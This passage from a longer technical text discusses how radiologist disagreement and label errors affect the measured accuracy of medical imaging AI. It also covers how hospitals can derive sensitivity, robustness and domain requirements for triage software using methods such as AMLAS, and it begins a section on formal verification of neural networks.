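| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Airspace opacity (a pale area in the lung) | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lung), at least moderate | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

No single method is best for all six findings, because radiologists disagree for different reasons. They disagree about fractures mostly because some readers overlook them. Once one reader points to the broken rib, the others usually see it too, so accepting any reader's mark works well. With oedema and heart size, readers see the same thing but apply different thresholds. In one case, an outvoted reader compared the heart's width with the chest's, and the measurement convinced the other two. A written threshold could have settled that case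 in advance. With pale areas in the lung, readers disagree about what the area represents, and Duggan and colleagues suggest that another kind of scan may be needed.

For pneumothorax, the vote raised agreement from 0.37 to 0.51, and two rounds of comments did not raise it further. In one radiograph, some readers saw air at the top of the left lung and others did not. Both panels discussed the image and reached opposite conclusions. Across all findings, panels resolved 88% of their internal disagreements within two rounds, so a panel can quickly agree on a label that another panel would reject.

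These values do not apply to the images a hospital ordinarily receives. Duggan and colleagues chose about 500 images that were probably abnormal, and the readers had no information about the patients. For pneumothorax and nodules, readers could also answer "hedge", which the researchers counted as "present". Agreement on nodules fell after discussion because the second panel chose "hedge" more often for them.

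Agreement on pneumothorax was higher in a recent study from Kenya than in Duggan and colleagues. *Clinician and radiologist chest radiography interpretation variability in a high-TB-burden setting* (Navuluri, Kipchirchir and colleagues, 2026) compared three independent readings of 240 radiographs, one by a Kenyan radiologist, one by a US radiologist and one by two US lung physicians working together. The readings agreed on pneumothorax in 94% of the images, with a kappa of 0.68, and on enlarged lymph nodes in 60%, with a kappa of 0.16. The readers worked from tablet photographs of the films, so good agreement on pneumothorax is evidently possible even when image quality is poor. The mix of cases more likely explains the difference between the two studies, since a large pneumothorax is much easier to agree on than a thin rim of air.

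### Descriptive and interpretive labels

A reader can give an image a descriptive label for what it looks like, such as "decreased translucency" for an area that is too pale, or an interpretive label for what the reader thinks is causing it, such as "infectious infiltrate". Li and colleagues arranged both types in one hierarchy, so that a radiologist who was unsure of the cause could choose the broader term. The two least experienced radiologists used "decreased translucency" for 51 and 31 images and "infectious infiltrate" for 0 and 2. The two most experienced never used "decreased translucency" and used "infectious infiltrate" for 30 and 13 images.

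Positive agreement was 0.84 for decreased translucency with all its subcategories, 0.50 for infiltrates of any kind and 0.11 for infectious infiltrates. Li and colleagues conclude that descriptive labels may help radiologists with different levels of experience to agree. Chance explains some of the difference between these figures, because readers who mark most of the images will often mark the same ones. But pneumothorax and pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) are also narrow categories, and their positive agreement was 0.53 and 0.61. *Performance and Agreement When Annotating Chest X-ray Text Reports* found the same contrast when people labelled written reports, with "infiltrate" among the labels they agreed on most and "pneumonia/infection" not among them.

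A descriptive label can still be vague. "Atelectasis" means that part of the lung has lost its air. One experienced radiologist marked it on 50 images, while the other five each marked it on between 9 and 25. The instructions did not distinguish thin bands of airless lung from the loss of air in a whole segment. Radiologists were also inconsistent with their own earlier labels. When the six labelled the same images again at least three weeks later, the lowest adjusted kappa between a reader's two rounds was 0.26, for infiltrates of any kind.

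Pehrson, Li and colleagues (2025) applied the scheme to findings outside the lung, such as fractures and medical devices, in *Clinicians' Agreement on Extrapulmonary Radiographic Findings in Chest X-Rays*. They describe the labels as consistent and reliable and report an adjusted kappa of 0.87, but positive agreement was 0.25. The images had been chosen for their lung findings, so many of the other findings were rare, and the high kappa mostly reflects agreement that they were absent. Positive agreement is the more relevant figure for a developer who needs examples of those findings.

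The largest of these labelling projects tried to define pneumonia by its appearance. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had released 112,000 chest radiographs with labels that a program extracted from the written reports. Such labels contain many errors. *Detection of the location of pneumothorax in chest X-rays* notes that the 5,302 images labelled "pneumothorax" include some without one. In *Augmenting the National Institutes of Health Chest Radiograph Dataset with Expert Annotations*, Shih, Wu and colleagues (2019) had 18 radiologists relabel 30,000 of the images for a competition run by the Radiological Society of North America. The readers drew boxes around pale areas and graded how likely each was to be pneumonia if the patient had a cough and fever. They had all first practised on the same 50 images and compared answers. Even so, of the 4,527 images that three radiologists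 read, 1,380 (30%) needed a further expert, either because no label had a majority or because only one reader had boxed an area.

Shih and colleagues kept only the shared area where boxes overlapped sufficiently, which also affected the reference standard. The average box therefore covered 51,063 pixels in the test set and 77,663 in the training set, where most images had one reader. A model that had learned the training labels perfectly would have a Dice score of 0.79 if it drew a box of the average training size around a box of the average test size.

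### Nodules on CT and tissue under the microscope

The Lung Image Database Consortium (LIDC), a US project that collected CT scans for research on nodule software, chose not to require its readers to agree. Armato and colleagues described the 1,018 scans in 2011. Four radiologists marked each scan separately, then saw the others' anonymous marks and could change their own. At least one of the four marked 2,669 lesions as nodules of 3 mm or more, but all four did so for only 928 (35%). A developer who counts every lesion marked by at least one radiologist therefore has almost three times as many nodules to find as one who requires all four to agree, so two papers that use the same scans can report very different sensitivities.

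Pathologists agree well on the most and least serious diagnoses but poorly on those in between. In a 2015 study by Elmore and colleagues, 115 US pathologists each diagnosed 60 breast biopsies from one slide per case. Their diagnoses matched the consensus of three experts on 96% of the invasive cancers, but on only 48% of the cases of atypia, in which the cells look abnormal without being cancerous. The study probably exaggerates the disagreement in routine care, where pathologists can ask for more slides or a colleague's opinion. It still suggests that "confirmed by biopsy" is a strong reference standard for invasive cancer but a weak one for atypia.

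### How label errors change the measured accuracy

Suppose one radiologist supplies the reference standard for 10,000 radiographs, 5% of which show a pneumothorax. The radiologist has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, and the model under test makes no mistakes.

| | Radiologist labels "pneumothorax" | Radiologist labels "none" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, flagged by the model | 450 | 50 | 500 |
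| No pneumothorax, not flagged | 190 | 9,310 | 9,500 |
| Total | 640 | 9,360 | 10,000 |

The model flags 450 of the 640 images labelled "pneumothorax", an apparent sensitivity of 70%, so it would fail a requirement to flag 90%. Berry warned that a model better than the experts would appear to make mistakes, and this problem is therefore serious even when the expert is good.

A perfect model's apparent sensitivity equals the radiologist's positive predictive value, so it depends on prevalence. The next table uses the same radiologist and assumes a second who is equally accurate and whose mistakes are unrelated to the first's.

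| Prevalence | Kappa between the two radiologists | Adjusted kappa | Apparent sensitivity of a perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.27 | 0.92 | 31% |
| 5% | 0.61 | 0.91 | 70% |
| 20% | 0.79 | 0.87 | 92% |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.78 | 98% |

The radiologists are equally good in every row, yet ordinary kappa rises steeply and then levels off, while the adjusted version falls. Neither is therefore a fixed property of the concept, and a paper that reports one should also report the prevalence. Test sets with many added positive cases are less affected by false positive labels, which is a good reason to use them, but the predictive values measured on them do not apply to a real queue.

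Label errors also make the difference between a mediocre model and a good one look smaller. At a prevalence of 5%, a model with a true sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% would appear to have a sensitivity of 65% if its mistakes were unrelated to the radiologist's. That is about 5 points below the perfect model's apparent sensitivity, although the true difference is 10 points.

Some real radiologists miss more than the invented one. In *Developing Deep Learning Models for Chest X-rays with Adjudicated Image Labels*, Steiner and Shetty (2019) describe a study by their Google colleagues Majkowska and others. Panels of three radiologists labelled the test images and settled disagreements by anonymous discussion. Four other radiologists then read the same images. They found about 79% of the pneumothoraces that the panels had identified in the NIH images, but only 52% of those in images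 from a group of Indian hospitals. Steiner and Shetty attribute the lower figure to harder cases. The panels' labels for 4,374 NIH images are public, so other developers can test against the same answers.

If testers know the reference reader's error rates, they can calculate the model's true sensitivity from its apparent sensitivity. But they can learn those rates only from a better reference standard. The calculation also assumes that the model and the reader make unrelated mistakes, yet some findings, such as a faint lung edge, are hard for both to detect.

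### Errors that readers share

In the calculation above, label errors make a perfect model look bad. When a model makes the same mistakes as its reference reader, label errors make it look better than it is. If software learned from radiologists who mistake certain skin folds for the edge of the lung, and other radiologists who make the same mistake label the test images, the software will score well on those skin folds while misreading every one.

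Some reference standards cannot reveal errors that the software and the radiologist share. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy*, a study of software that looks for blood clots in the lung's arteries, accepted the answer whenever the software and the radiologist's report agreed. Experts reviewed only the disagreements. This saves much work, but a clot that both the software and the radiologist missed counts as a correct negative. The experts could also see the software's output, which may have influenced them.

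Reader agreement therefore cannot establish that the readers are right. Steiner and Shetty show a radiograph on which the individual radiologists agreed but were wrong by the panel's standard, because they missed air at the top of the left lung that the panel found. Duggan and colleagues had no CT scans, so they could not tell which of their two panels was right about the disputed pneumothorax. Low agreement is more informative, because two readers who contradict each other about the same image cannot both be right.

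### What better reference standards cost

**Adjudication** takes readers' time. In Duggan and colleagues' procedure, a disputed image could need nine readings by each panel. A method that needs fewer readings is to have two people read every image and a third read only the images on which they disagree. On the invented table of 1,000 images, this takes 2,060 readings instead of 3,000 and gives the same labels as a three-reader vote, because a third vote cannot overturn two that agree.

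A majority vote helps more when the readers' mistakes are unrelated. If three of the invented radiologists made unrelated mistakes, their majority vote would raise the apparent sensitivity of the perfect model from 70% to 98%, and two such panels would agree with a kappa of 0.95. Duggan and colleagues' panels reached only 0.51 for pneumothorax, so real readers either share many mistakes or are individually much worse than the invented ones. Discussion can correct some shared mistakes, but it gives confident people more influence. In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of retinal photographs, a senior eye doctor decided the cases that three specialists could not settle. This method guarantees an answer, but that answer may be one person's opinion.

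Adjudication also hides how much the readers disagreed. In *Beyond Cancer Detection*, five experienced breast radiologists graded how strongly normal breast tissue took up contrast dye, with a kappa of 0.54. They then agreed on one grade for each image, which the researchers used as the ground truth. A user who sees only the model's accuracy against the consensus cannot know that the grade was so uncertain.

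**Confirming tests** can reveal mistakes that all the readers share, but they cost money and may involve radiation or a needle. They also distort estimates of the software's accuracy if doctors order them in response to its output. Suppose that software flags 80 of 100 patients who have a pneumothorax, and that all 80 have a CT scan but only 5 of the other 20 do. The scans confirm 85 pneumothoraces, 80 of which the software flagged, so its sensitivity appears to be 94% when it is really 80%.

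The developers must also decide how to label an original image that does not show the patient's disease. *Evaluation of the Applicability of an Overseas-Trained Artificial Intelligence System*, a Japanese study of mammography software, used pathology and MRI to locate each cancer. If two radiologists still could not see it on the mammogram, the study labelled the image negative. This avoids counting it as an error when the software misses a cancer that the image does not show. But the resulting sensitivity applies only to visible cancers, and a woman who wants to know whether a negative result rules out cancer needs a figure that also includes the cancers her mammogram might not show.

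Checking a label by follow-up takes time, and some patients never return. It suits cancers, which eventually grow, better than pneumothorax. A small pneumothorax may heal before the next radiograph, so a clear image a week later does not prove that the first one was clear.

**Keeping the disagreement as a probability** preserves information that the other methods discard. If a share q of the readers marked an image, developers can train the model with the loss

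−q·log(s) − (1 − q)·log(1 − s)

where s is the model's score. The loss is lowest when s equals q, so for an image that two out of three readers marked, training pushes the score towards 0.67. The cost is several independent readings of each training image, and three readers can give only four different values of q. The score also predicts how radiologists would vote, which is not the same as the probability that there is air around the lung. Shih and colleagues published one version of their labels with the readers' separate opinions and grades, and another in which they dropped the low-probability boxes and merged the medium and high grades. A developer who has only the second version cannot recover the original grades.

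Testers can keep the uncertainty too, by reporting a range. Suppose software flags 38 of the 40 images that both readers marked in the invented table, and 30 of the 60 that only one reader marked. Its sensitivity is 95% if the disputed images count as negative and 68% if they count as positive. This range is inconvenient for the manufacturer because it doesn't settle whether the software meets a 90% requirement, but the hospital can see from it that the result depends mainly on what counts as a pneumothorax.

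### How one hospital judged its tools' reference standards

*Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) reports on 11 months of fieldwork in 2019 in the radiology department of a large US hospital. The researchers observed 31 meetings and conducted 22 interviews while the department's physicians evaluated five tools. The tools estimated bone age, outlined brain tumours, looked for breast cancer on mammograms and on ultrasound, and sorted chest radiographs by urgency.

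The physicians checked the published AUCs, then the qualifications of the people who had labeled the images. They were satisfied with all five tools on paper and tested each one on their own hospital's images. The results were much worse than they expected. When they looked for reasons, they found that the readers in the mammography developers' study had not seen the patients' earlier mammograms, because the developers wanted a fair comparison with software that analyzes only the current image. Comparing current images with earlier ones is an essential part of a radiologist's job, so the labels came from experts who were not allowed to work as they normally do.

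The physicians' own labels were no more reliable. When they projected the reference outline of a brain tumour, they saw patches in its centre and argued about how each of them would have drawn it. Their field had several standards for outlining tumours that gave different results. One physician said of expert labels in general, "All we have for the ground truth is the radiologists". For the breast tools, the physicians knew that biopsies and long-term follow-up would give better labels, but they had used one radiologist's judgment for most cases.

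Lebovitz and colleagues argue that the labels record experts' answers but leave out the practices that make those answers reliable, such as comparing earlier images and consulting colleagues. The observations support this, but they cannot show how much of the poor performance the labels caused, because the trials also used different patients. The study gives no accuracy figures for the trials, and it covers only one hospital and tools that are now old.

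The hospital went ahead with three of the tools and left the two breast tools undecided. It kept the brain tumour tool because the existing method of measuring tumours was so poor that the physicians thought almost anything would be an improvement. For the chest tool, they relabelled an enlarged heart from "abnormal" to "normal", which changed how many patients the tool moved up the queue. Because a radiologist would still read every image, they were willing to accept false alarms from this tool as long as it did not miss urgent cases.

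## Case studies of writing safety requirements

No software finds every pneumothorax, so before anyone can write a requirement, a hospital has to decide how many missed cases it can tolerate. One method is to calculate that limit from the harm a missed case can cause.

### From tolerable harm to a required sensitivity

Every figure in this example is invented. A group of hospitals takes 100,000 chest radiographs a year, and 1% of them, or 1,000, show a pneumothorax. If the triage software misses one, the patient waits in the ordinary queue, and the delay harms 5% of those who wait. The hospitals decide to tolerate at most two such harms a year. Two harms correspond to 2 / 0.05 = 40 missed cases, so the software must flag the other 960, a sensitivity of 96%. In symbols:

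Se ≥ 1 − H / (N·p·h)

N is the number of radiographs per year, p is the prevalence, h is the share of delayed patients who are harmed, and H is the tolerable number of harms.

At a specificity of 95%, the software also flags 5% of the 99,000 radiographs without a pneumothorax. That makes 4,950 false alarms a year, or about 14 a day, compared with two or three correct alarms a day. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

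| Assumption changed | Tolerable misses a year | Required sensitivity | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 of 1,000 | 96% | 14 |
| Prevalence 0.5% | 40 of 500 | 92% | 14 |
| Prevalence 2% | 40 of 2,000 | 98% | 13 |
| Delay harms 1% | 200 of 1,000 | 80% | 14 |
| Delay harms 20% | 10 of 1,000 | 99% | 14 |
| Specificity 99% | 40 of 1,000 | 96% | 3 |

Doubling the number of radiographs, the prevalence or the harm rate halves the share of cases that the software may miss. A hospital can count its radiographs and pneumothoraces, but the harm rate is very hard to measure because doctors do not delay treatment on purpose to find out. If expert estimates ranged from 1% to 20%, the required sensitivity could be anything from 80% to 99%. In practice, the uncertainty in the required sensitivity therefore comes mostly from the harm rate. The calculation does not determine the specificity,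 on which the number of false alarms almost entirely depends.

The calculation also assumes that the missed cases are as dangerous as the others. In Huang and colleagues' study, most of the missed cases were small or doubtful. If such cases rarely lead to harm, 96% is stricter than necessary. But software could reach 96% while missing the 40 largest pneumothoraces, so a manufacturer should set a separate, higher figure for large ones.

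A fixed limit on harm can also exclude useful software. Without software, all 1,000 patients would wait and 50 would come to harm. Software with a sensitivity of 80% would fail the requirement but still reduce the number harmed to 10.

Aviation engineers also work backwards from an acceptable failure probability to a limit on a model's miss rate. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) discusses a camera system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The safety assessment allows the sign detector, which examines 12 successive images, a failure probability of 2 in 10,000. If one detection were enough and misses were independent, the detector could miss the sign in 49% of images and still meet this limit, because 0.49¹² is about 2 in 10,000. The real limit per image is likely to be much stricter, because successive images look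 alike and the detector will tend to miss the sign in several of them together. A triage model usually gets only one radiograph per patient, so its miss rate per image is also its miss rate per patient.

### The six stages of AMLAS

Such a calculation is one step in a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method for building the safety case for a learned component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages. The last column applies them to the invented triage software.

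| Stage | What the developers do | Triage software for pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decide which safety requirements of the whole system fall to the model | Missed flags may cause at most two harms a year; a radiologist still reads every image |
| 2. Requirements | Translate these into measurable performance and robustness | Flag 96% of CT-confirmed cases, at any exposure within a stated range |
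| 3. Data | State how relevant, complete, accurate and balanced the data must be | Include every scanner model in use, and label the images from CT |
| 4. Model learning | Train the model, test it internally and log the design choices | Record why the team chose this threshold |
| 5. Verification | Test on data that the developers have not seen, or prove properties mathematically | Measure sensitivity on the withheld images |
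| 6. Deployment | Test the model in the real system and plan its monitoring | Check that a flag moves the image up the worklist |

In each stage, the developers draw part of a diagram that breaks a claim into smaller claims until evidence supports each one. AMLAS supplies templates for these diagrams. The developers also have to write down their assumptions, for example that the hospital has identified the right hazards. If the model fails a test in stage 5, they may have to go back and collect more data or reconsider the requirement.

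The translation in stage 2 is the hardest part to justify. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses a stop-sign detector as an example. Stage 1 gives it three requirements: to detect a sign in 95% of video frames within 80 metres, to report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and to place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. Stage 2 replaces all three with a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a single score that combines missed signs, false detections and misplaced signs. A detector could miss more signs and still keep the same score by making fewer false detections. Paterson and colleagues accept that developers must show that the original requirements still hold, and the 2021 guidance warns against relying on a single measure.

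Two medical examples in the guidance show why the data need their own requirements. In one, a model for acute kidney failure was trained on the records of patients who were 93.6% male, although hospitals would use the model for both sexes. In the other, the measured errors of an unchanged retinal model fell by 30% when adjudicated labels replaced a majority vote of the same three specialists. The 96% requirement is just as sensitive to the labels. Even a perfect model would fail it if the labels came from the single hypothetical radiologist in the earlier calculation of label errors.

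### What medicine had to add

Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022), in *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*, compared AMLAS with the practice of two manufacturers. One makes software that acts as the second reader of mammograms, and the other makes software that predicts which patients will need unplanned hospital care. Each company attended three one-hour workshops.

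Both companies were already familiar with much of AMLAS. They tested their models on data held back from training, and they accepted that safety depends on the whole clinical pathway. But they chose performance measures and treated good results as evidence of safety, without explicitly deriving their requirements from hazards in that pathway. The company that predicts hospital care, for example, required an AUC above 0.80 and no false negatives for extreme events such as deaths. A minimum AUC does not limit how many cases a model misses at the threshold in use. No finite test can show that a model will never miss a death, and the only sure way to avoid missing one is to flag every patient.

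The review also found gaps in AMLAS. AMLAS did not specify where doctors and other health professionals should take part, gave the hospital no explicit role in deployment, and had no separate stages for monitoring and modifying the model afterwards. NHS Digital, which then ran the health service's information systems in England, addressed these gaps in 2023 with its *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*. The guidance names the steps that need health professionals, such as describing the clinical pathway and judging whether the data suit it. It also adds a requirement on drift, which developers set in stage 2 and show they have met in stage 6. The manufacturer and the hospital must agree who monitors the model and who manages changes to it.

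The guidance also warns that good overall performance can hide failures on rare forms of a disease. A manufacturer could set a separate requirement for these forms, which for pneumothorax might include air trapped in a pocket. The guidance contains no thresholds, so it helps manufacturers decide which requirements to write but not how strict to make them.

Two hospital projects suggest that these additions were needed. Paterson and colleagues describe a system for diagnosing prostate cancer whose deployment revealed a new hazard. The system could correctly classify a sample as cancer but mark too little of the tissue on its map, so the team had to revisit its hazard analysis. The other project, on software that recommends drug and fluid doses for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), had significant difficulty defining its scope and safety requirements. Clinicians, developers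 and safety engineers had to work out together which treatments would be unsafe and how the software might lead to them.

These cases are good evidence that people can apply AMLAS to medical software, and they show where the work is difficult. They do not show that AMLAS makes software safer, because they do not compare similar products developed with and without it. They are also not independent, since researchers who wrote AMLAS took part in both hospital projects and in the review. The review's other authors came from NHS Digital and two companies, Kheiron Medical Technologies and Health Navigator. Teams that tried AMLAS and gave up are also less likely to have published anything.

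### The operational design domain of an imaging model

A required sensitivity of 96% means little until the manufacturer states which images it applies to. The operational design domain is the set of stated conditions under which a system is designed to work. For a learned model, Pai defines it as the part of the requirements that describes the model's possible inputs. The conditions include weather and lighting for road vehicles, and the scanner and its settings for imaging. The intended use often leaves out the scanner and its settings, even though a model can perform much worse when the equipment changes. According to *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation* (2026), Mårtensson and colleagues found major losses in performance when a model received MRI scans from scanners and protocols that differed from those in its training data.

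The conditions in this table are invented.

| Element | Condition | How the software can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner | Three named detector models | From the data stored with the image |
| Protocol | Exposure within a stated range, standard image processing | Partly from the stored data |
| View | Posteroanterior, patient standing | From the stored data, which may be wrong |
| Patient group | Aged 18 or over | From the date of birth |
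| Exclusions | Chest drain in place, one lung removed | From the medical record, or with a second model |
| Outside these conditions | Display "not analysed" and leave the image's place in the queue unchanged | Testers submit images that break each condition |

The last row is easy to forget. If the software leaves an unsuitable image unflagged, staff may think that it looked for a pneumothorax and found none. The mammography company in Laher and colleagues' review already excludes from analysis any images that its software cannot read. An exclusion is much less useful if the software cannot detect the images it covers, because the hospital must then rely on busy staff to remember it.

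Narrowing the domain makes a sensitivity requirement easier to meet but may not reduce harm. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 hypothetical patients with a pneumothorax have their radiographs taken in bed, which is outside the domain. These patients wait in the ordinary queue, and the delay harms 10 of them, five times the tolerable number, even if the software finds every pneumothorax within its domain. The manufacturer should therefore also state what share of the hospital's patients the domain covers.

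### Robustness requirements based on human vision

Images also vary within the domain, so a robustness requirement has to state how much variation the model must tolerate. Salay and Czarnecki's invariants require the output to stay the same after a harmless change, but somebody has to decide how large a harmless change can be. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) bases this limit on human vision. If a change to an image does not affect people's answers, it should not affect the model's.

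Hu and colleagues started with 50 image changes from public software libraries. With the help of a checklist of hazards for computer vision, they narrowed these down to eight, including frost, blur, brightness and noise. They could not simply set a limit on each adjustment, because the same increase in brightness improves a dark picture and spoils a bright one. They therefore measured the visual change:

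Δv = 1 − VIF

Visual information fidelity (VIF) estimates how well a changed image preserves the visible information in the original. Δv is 0 if people cannot see the change or if it improves the image, and approaches 1 as the image becomes unrecognisable.

About 2,000 people then tried to recognise cars in changed photographs, and the researchers estimated how much change people could tolerate. For frost, this gave two requirements. The model's accuracy must not fall when Δv is at most 0.84, and the share of images on which it keeps its original answer must not fall when Δv is at most 0.91. Testers can check the second requirement without knowing the correct answers. When Hu and colleagues applied such requirements to 13 existing models, they found failures that other methods had not detected.

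*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) extended the experiments to 14 changes and 7,718 people. The gap between people and models was larger than earlier work had suggested. Some changes affected people in similar ways, so one experiment might provide the limits for several changes.

The method compares a model only with its own performance on unchanged images. A program that never flags anything therefore passes, as it does with the invariants, so robustness requirements must accompany a requirement like the 96% sensitivity.

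The basic idea applies to radiographs, but the limits do not. New limits would be expensive to measure, because almost anyone can recognise a car but only trained readers can reliably find a pneumothorax. Radiologists also contradict their own earlier answers on unchanged images, so an experimenter would have to show them some unchanged images twice to find out how many of their different answers the distortion caused.

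Δv is also poorly suited to this task. VIF relies on the statistics of natural scenes and gives a single value for the whole image. A slight blur that barely alters a radiograph overall can erase the thin line at the edge of the lung. The limits would have to depend on the finding and probably on its size. In a hypothetical experiment, radiologists find 90% of large pneumothoraces at blur levels 0 to 3, but the share of small ones they find drops from 70% to 40% at level 2. A manufacturer could then require stable performance up to level 3 for large pneumothoraces and level 1 for small ones. These limits would not protect any ability the software has to detect air that no radiologist can see.

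The distortions also have to suit the type of image. Frost, for example, does not occur on radiographs. *MedMNIST-C* (2024) provides distortions designed for particular tasks and types of image, covering 12 data sets and nine types of imaging. Before testing a model on distorted images, developers could show them to radiologists to find out how much distortion is tolerable.

### How the choice of metric expresses a clinical aim

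The choice of metric can decide which version of a model looks best. Suppose that the invented triage software can run at either of two thresholds:

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 96% | 90% |
| Specificity | 95% | 98% |
| Missed cases a year | 40 | 100 |
| Expected harms a year | 2 | 5 |
| False alarms a year | 4,950 | 1,980 |
| Accuracy (share of correct answers) | 95.0% | 97.9% |
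| F1 score | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| Youden index (Se + Sp − 1) | 0.91 | 0.88 |

The F1 score combines sensitivity and precision. With TP for correct flags, FP for false alarms and FN for misses, it is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). The higher threshold has the better accuracy and F1, although it leads to more than twice as many harms. Accuracy gives a missed pneumothorax the same weight as a false alarm, and F1 gives it only about three to six times the weight at these thresholds. The lower threshold has the better Youden index, which gives a miss the weight of 99 false alarms. That weight arises only because there are 99 times as many images without a pneumothorax as with one, and none of the three metrics' weights comes from a clinical judgment.

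The higher threshold avoids 2,970 false alarms but adds 60 misses, so a hospital can decide directly whether one more miss is worse than about 50 more false alarms. If it is, the hospital should choose the lower threshold. The mammography company in Laher and colleagues' review argued that "if the model is more accurate with its binary decision it is safer", but here the more accurate setting is more dangerous. Under the NHS guidance, manufacturers should justify their choice of metric on grounds of clinical and patient safety.

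Metrics Reloaded, a framework that an international group of imaging researchers published in 2024, has developers describe the clinical problem before choosing metrics. The description includes how rare the finding is and whether some errors are worse than others. The same approach helps when a model outlines a structure in an image. A doctor who wants to know whether a kidney is growing needs the error in its volume in millilitres, while a surgeon who plans to cut along the outline needs to know how far the outline is from the real edge.

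### What hospital staff ask for besides accuracy

For *Non-Functional Requirements in Medical Imaging*, Vallentin (2024) interviewed a chief radiographer at a Danish hospital and spent two days observing about 20 radiographers and radiologists. Their main concern was time, and most did not use a program that showed scans at a higher resolution, because it took too long to open. They wanted all the important information in one interface, few false positives, and software that could handle unusual patients and positions. The chief radiographer doubted that current products would pay for themselves, since a radiologist still has to check every result.

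Vallentin acknowledges that this is weak evidence about hospitals in general, because one person collected and interpreted all the data at a single site. Interviews can show what matters to staff, but someone still has to set the limits, and the resulting requirements are unfinished. One specifies a false positive percentage "under XX%", and the numbers for speed are also blank.

A much larger project also had difficulty with this step. *Integrating Participatory Social Innovation Into Requirements Engineering for AI Health Care Solutions* (Dantas, 2026) describes RadioVal, a European project on software that uses MRI scans to predict how a breast cancer will respond to chemotherapy given before surgery. The project consulted 148 people, including patients, health professionals, regulators and developers. The team wrote 218 requirements based on these consultations, the project's funding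 contract and the law, and accepted 184 of them. Besides requirements for the software, they include broader ones about care, such as a patient's wish to understand the available treatments at all times.

Five experts from the project ranked each requirement as "must have", "should have", "could have" or "will not have". They disagreed most about preventing racial bias in predictions. Three ranked it as a "must have" because such bias is unacceptable. The other two ranked it as a "could have" because the available training data contained too little information on race. Under the project's scoring rule, these votes average out to a "should have". This result is misleading because it combines how important the requirement is with how easily the team can meet it. Recording the two separately would have shown that the requirement was important but the project lacked the data to test it.

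The University of York's *1.3.1 Validation of safety requirements* gives examples of what staff might ask of an autonomous infusion pump in intensive care. These include training that maintains their own clinical skills, a manual override and alerts that show what the pump is doing. One requirement is that the system "shall avoid alert fatigue or overload". This is untestable as written, but a hospital could ask its staff how many alerts a day they can handle. If they could handle five a day from the invented triage software, it could send 1,825 a year. At a sensitivity of 96%, 960 of these would be correct, leaving room for 865 false alarms. To stay within that limit, the software's specificity would have to rise from 95% to 99.1%.

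## Mathematical proofs about models

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a requirement for every input of a stated kind. The requirement has an input condition P and an output condition Q, and the proof must establish, for a model F, that

for every input x, if P(x) holds, then Q(F(x)) holds.

For the triage software, P(x) would ideally be "x shows a pneumothorax" and Q would be "the score exceeds the threshold". Because of the grounding problem, nobody can write this P as a condition on pixel brightness. Most proofs about image models therefore concern a requirement that doesn't mention the finding.

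### Local robustness

That requirement is local robustness. A researcher takes one image x, lets every pixel become brighter or darker by up to a small amount ε, and tries to prove that the model's answer stays the same:

for every image x′, if |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel i, then F(x′) = F(x)

Pixel brightness usually runs from 0 to 1, and a common choice of ε is 1/255, one step on a scale of 256 grey levels. Testers can try only a sample of the altered images. If each pixel of a 512 × 512 radiograph can go up one step, go down one step or stay the same, the number of possible images has about 125,000 digits.

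A larger ε doesn't always make a better requirement. Suppose a faint lung edge is six grey levels brighter than its surroundings. With ε = 3/255, the permitted changes can erase the edge by darkening it three levels and brightening its surroundings by three. The model would then have to flag a pneumothorax that nobody can see. But a change of one or two grey levels is much smaller than the difference between two scanners, so a proof at that scale doesn't help a hospital predict how the model will behave on a new scanner.

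A different input condition suits changes in overall brightness better. If the same amount α is added to every pixel, with α between −0.1 and 0.1, the brightness can change by up to 25 grey levels while the lung edge keeps its contrast. This requirement is also easier to prove because only α varies.

### Interval propagation and star sets

A network consists of units, each of which multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and, in many image networks, replaces a negative sum with zero. The simplest way to prove something about a network is interval propagation, in which a program starts with the lowest and highest value of each pixel and calculates a lowest and highest value for each unit in turn.

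A unit might compute z = 2a − b, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. z is lowest when a is lowest and b is highest, which gives 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5. Its highest value is 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. Because the lowest value is above zero, this proves that z is positive for every a and b in the two ranges.

The intervals become less accurate in the next layer. Suppose a second unit computes u = 2a + b, which lies between 0.9 and 1.5, and a third computes y = u − z. From the intervals for u and z, the program calculates that y lies between 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2 and 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0, so it cannot prove that y is positive. In fact y = (2a + b) − (2a − b) = 2b, which is always between 0.2 and 0.6. The calculated interval is three times as wide because it combines values of u and z that cannot occur together. For example, the lowest u requires a = 0.4, but the highest z requires a = 0.6. Each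 further layer can add to this error, and in a deep network the final interval is often too wide to prove anything useful.

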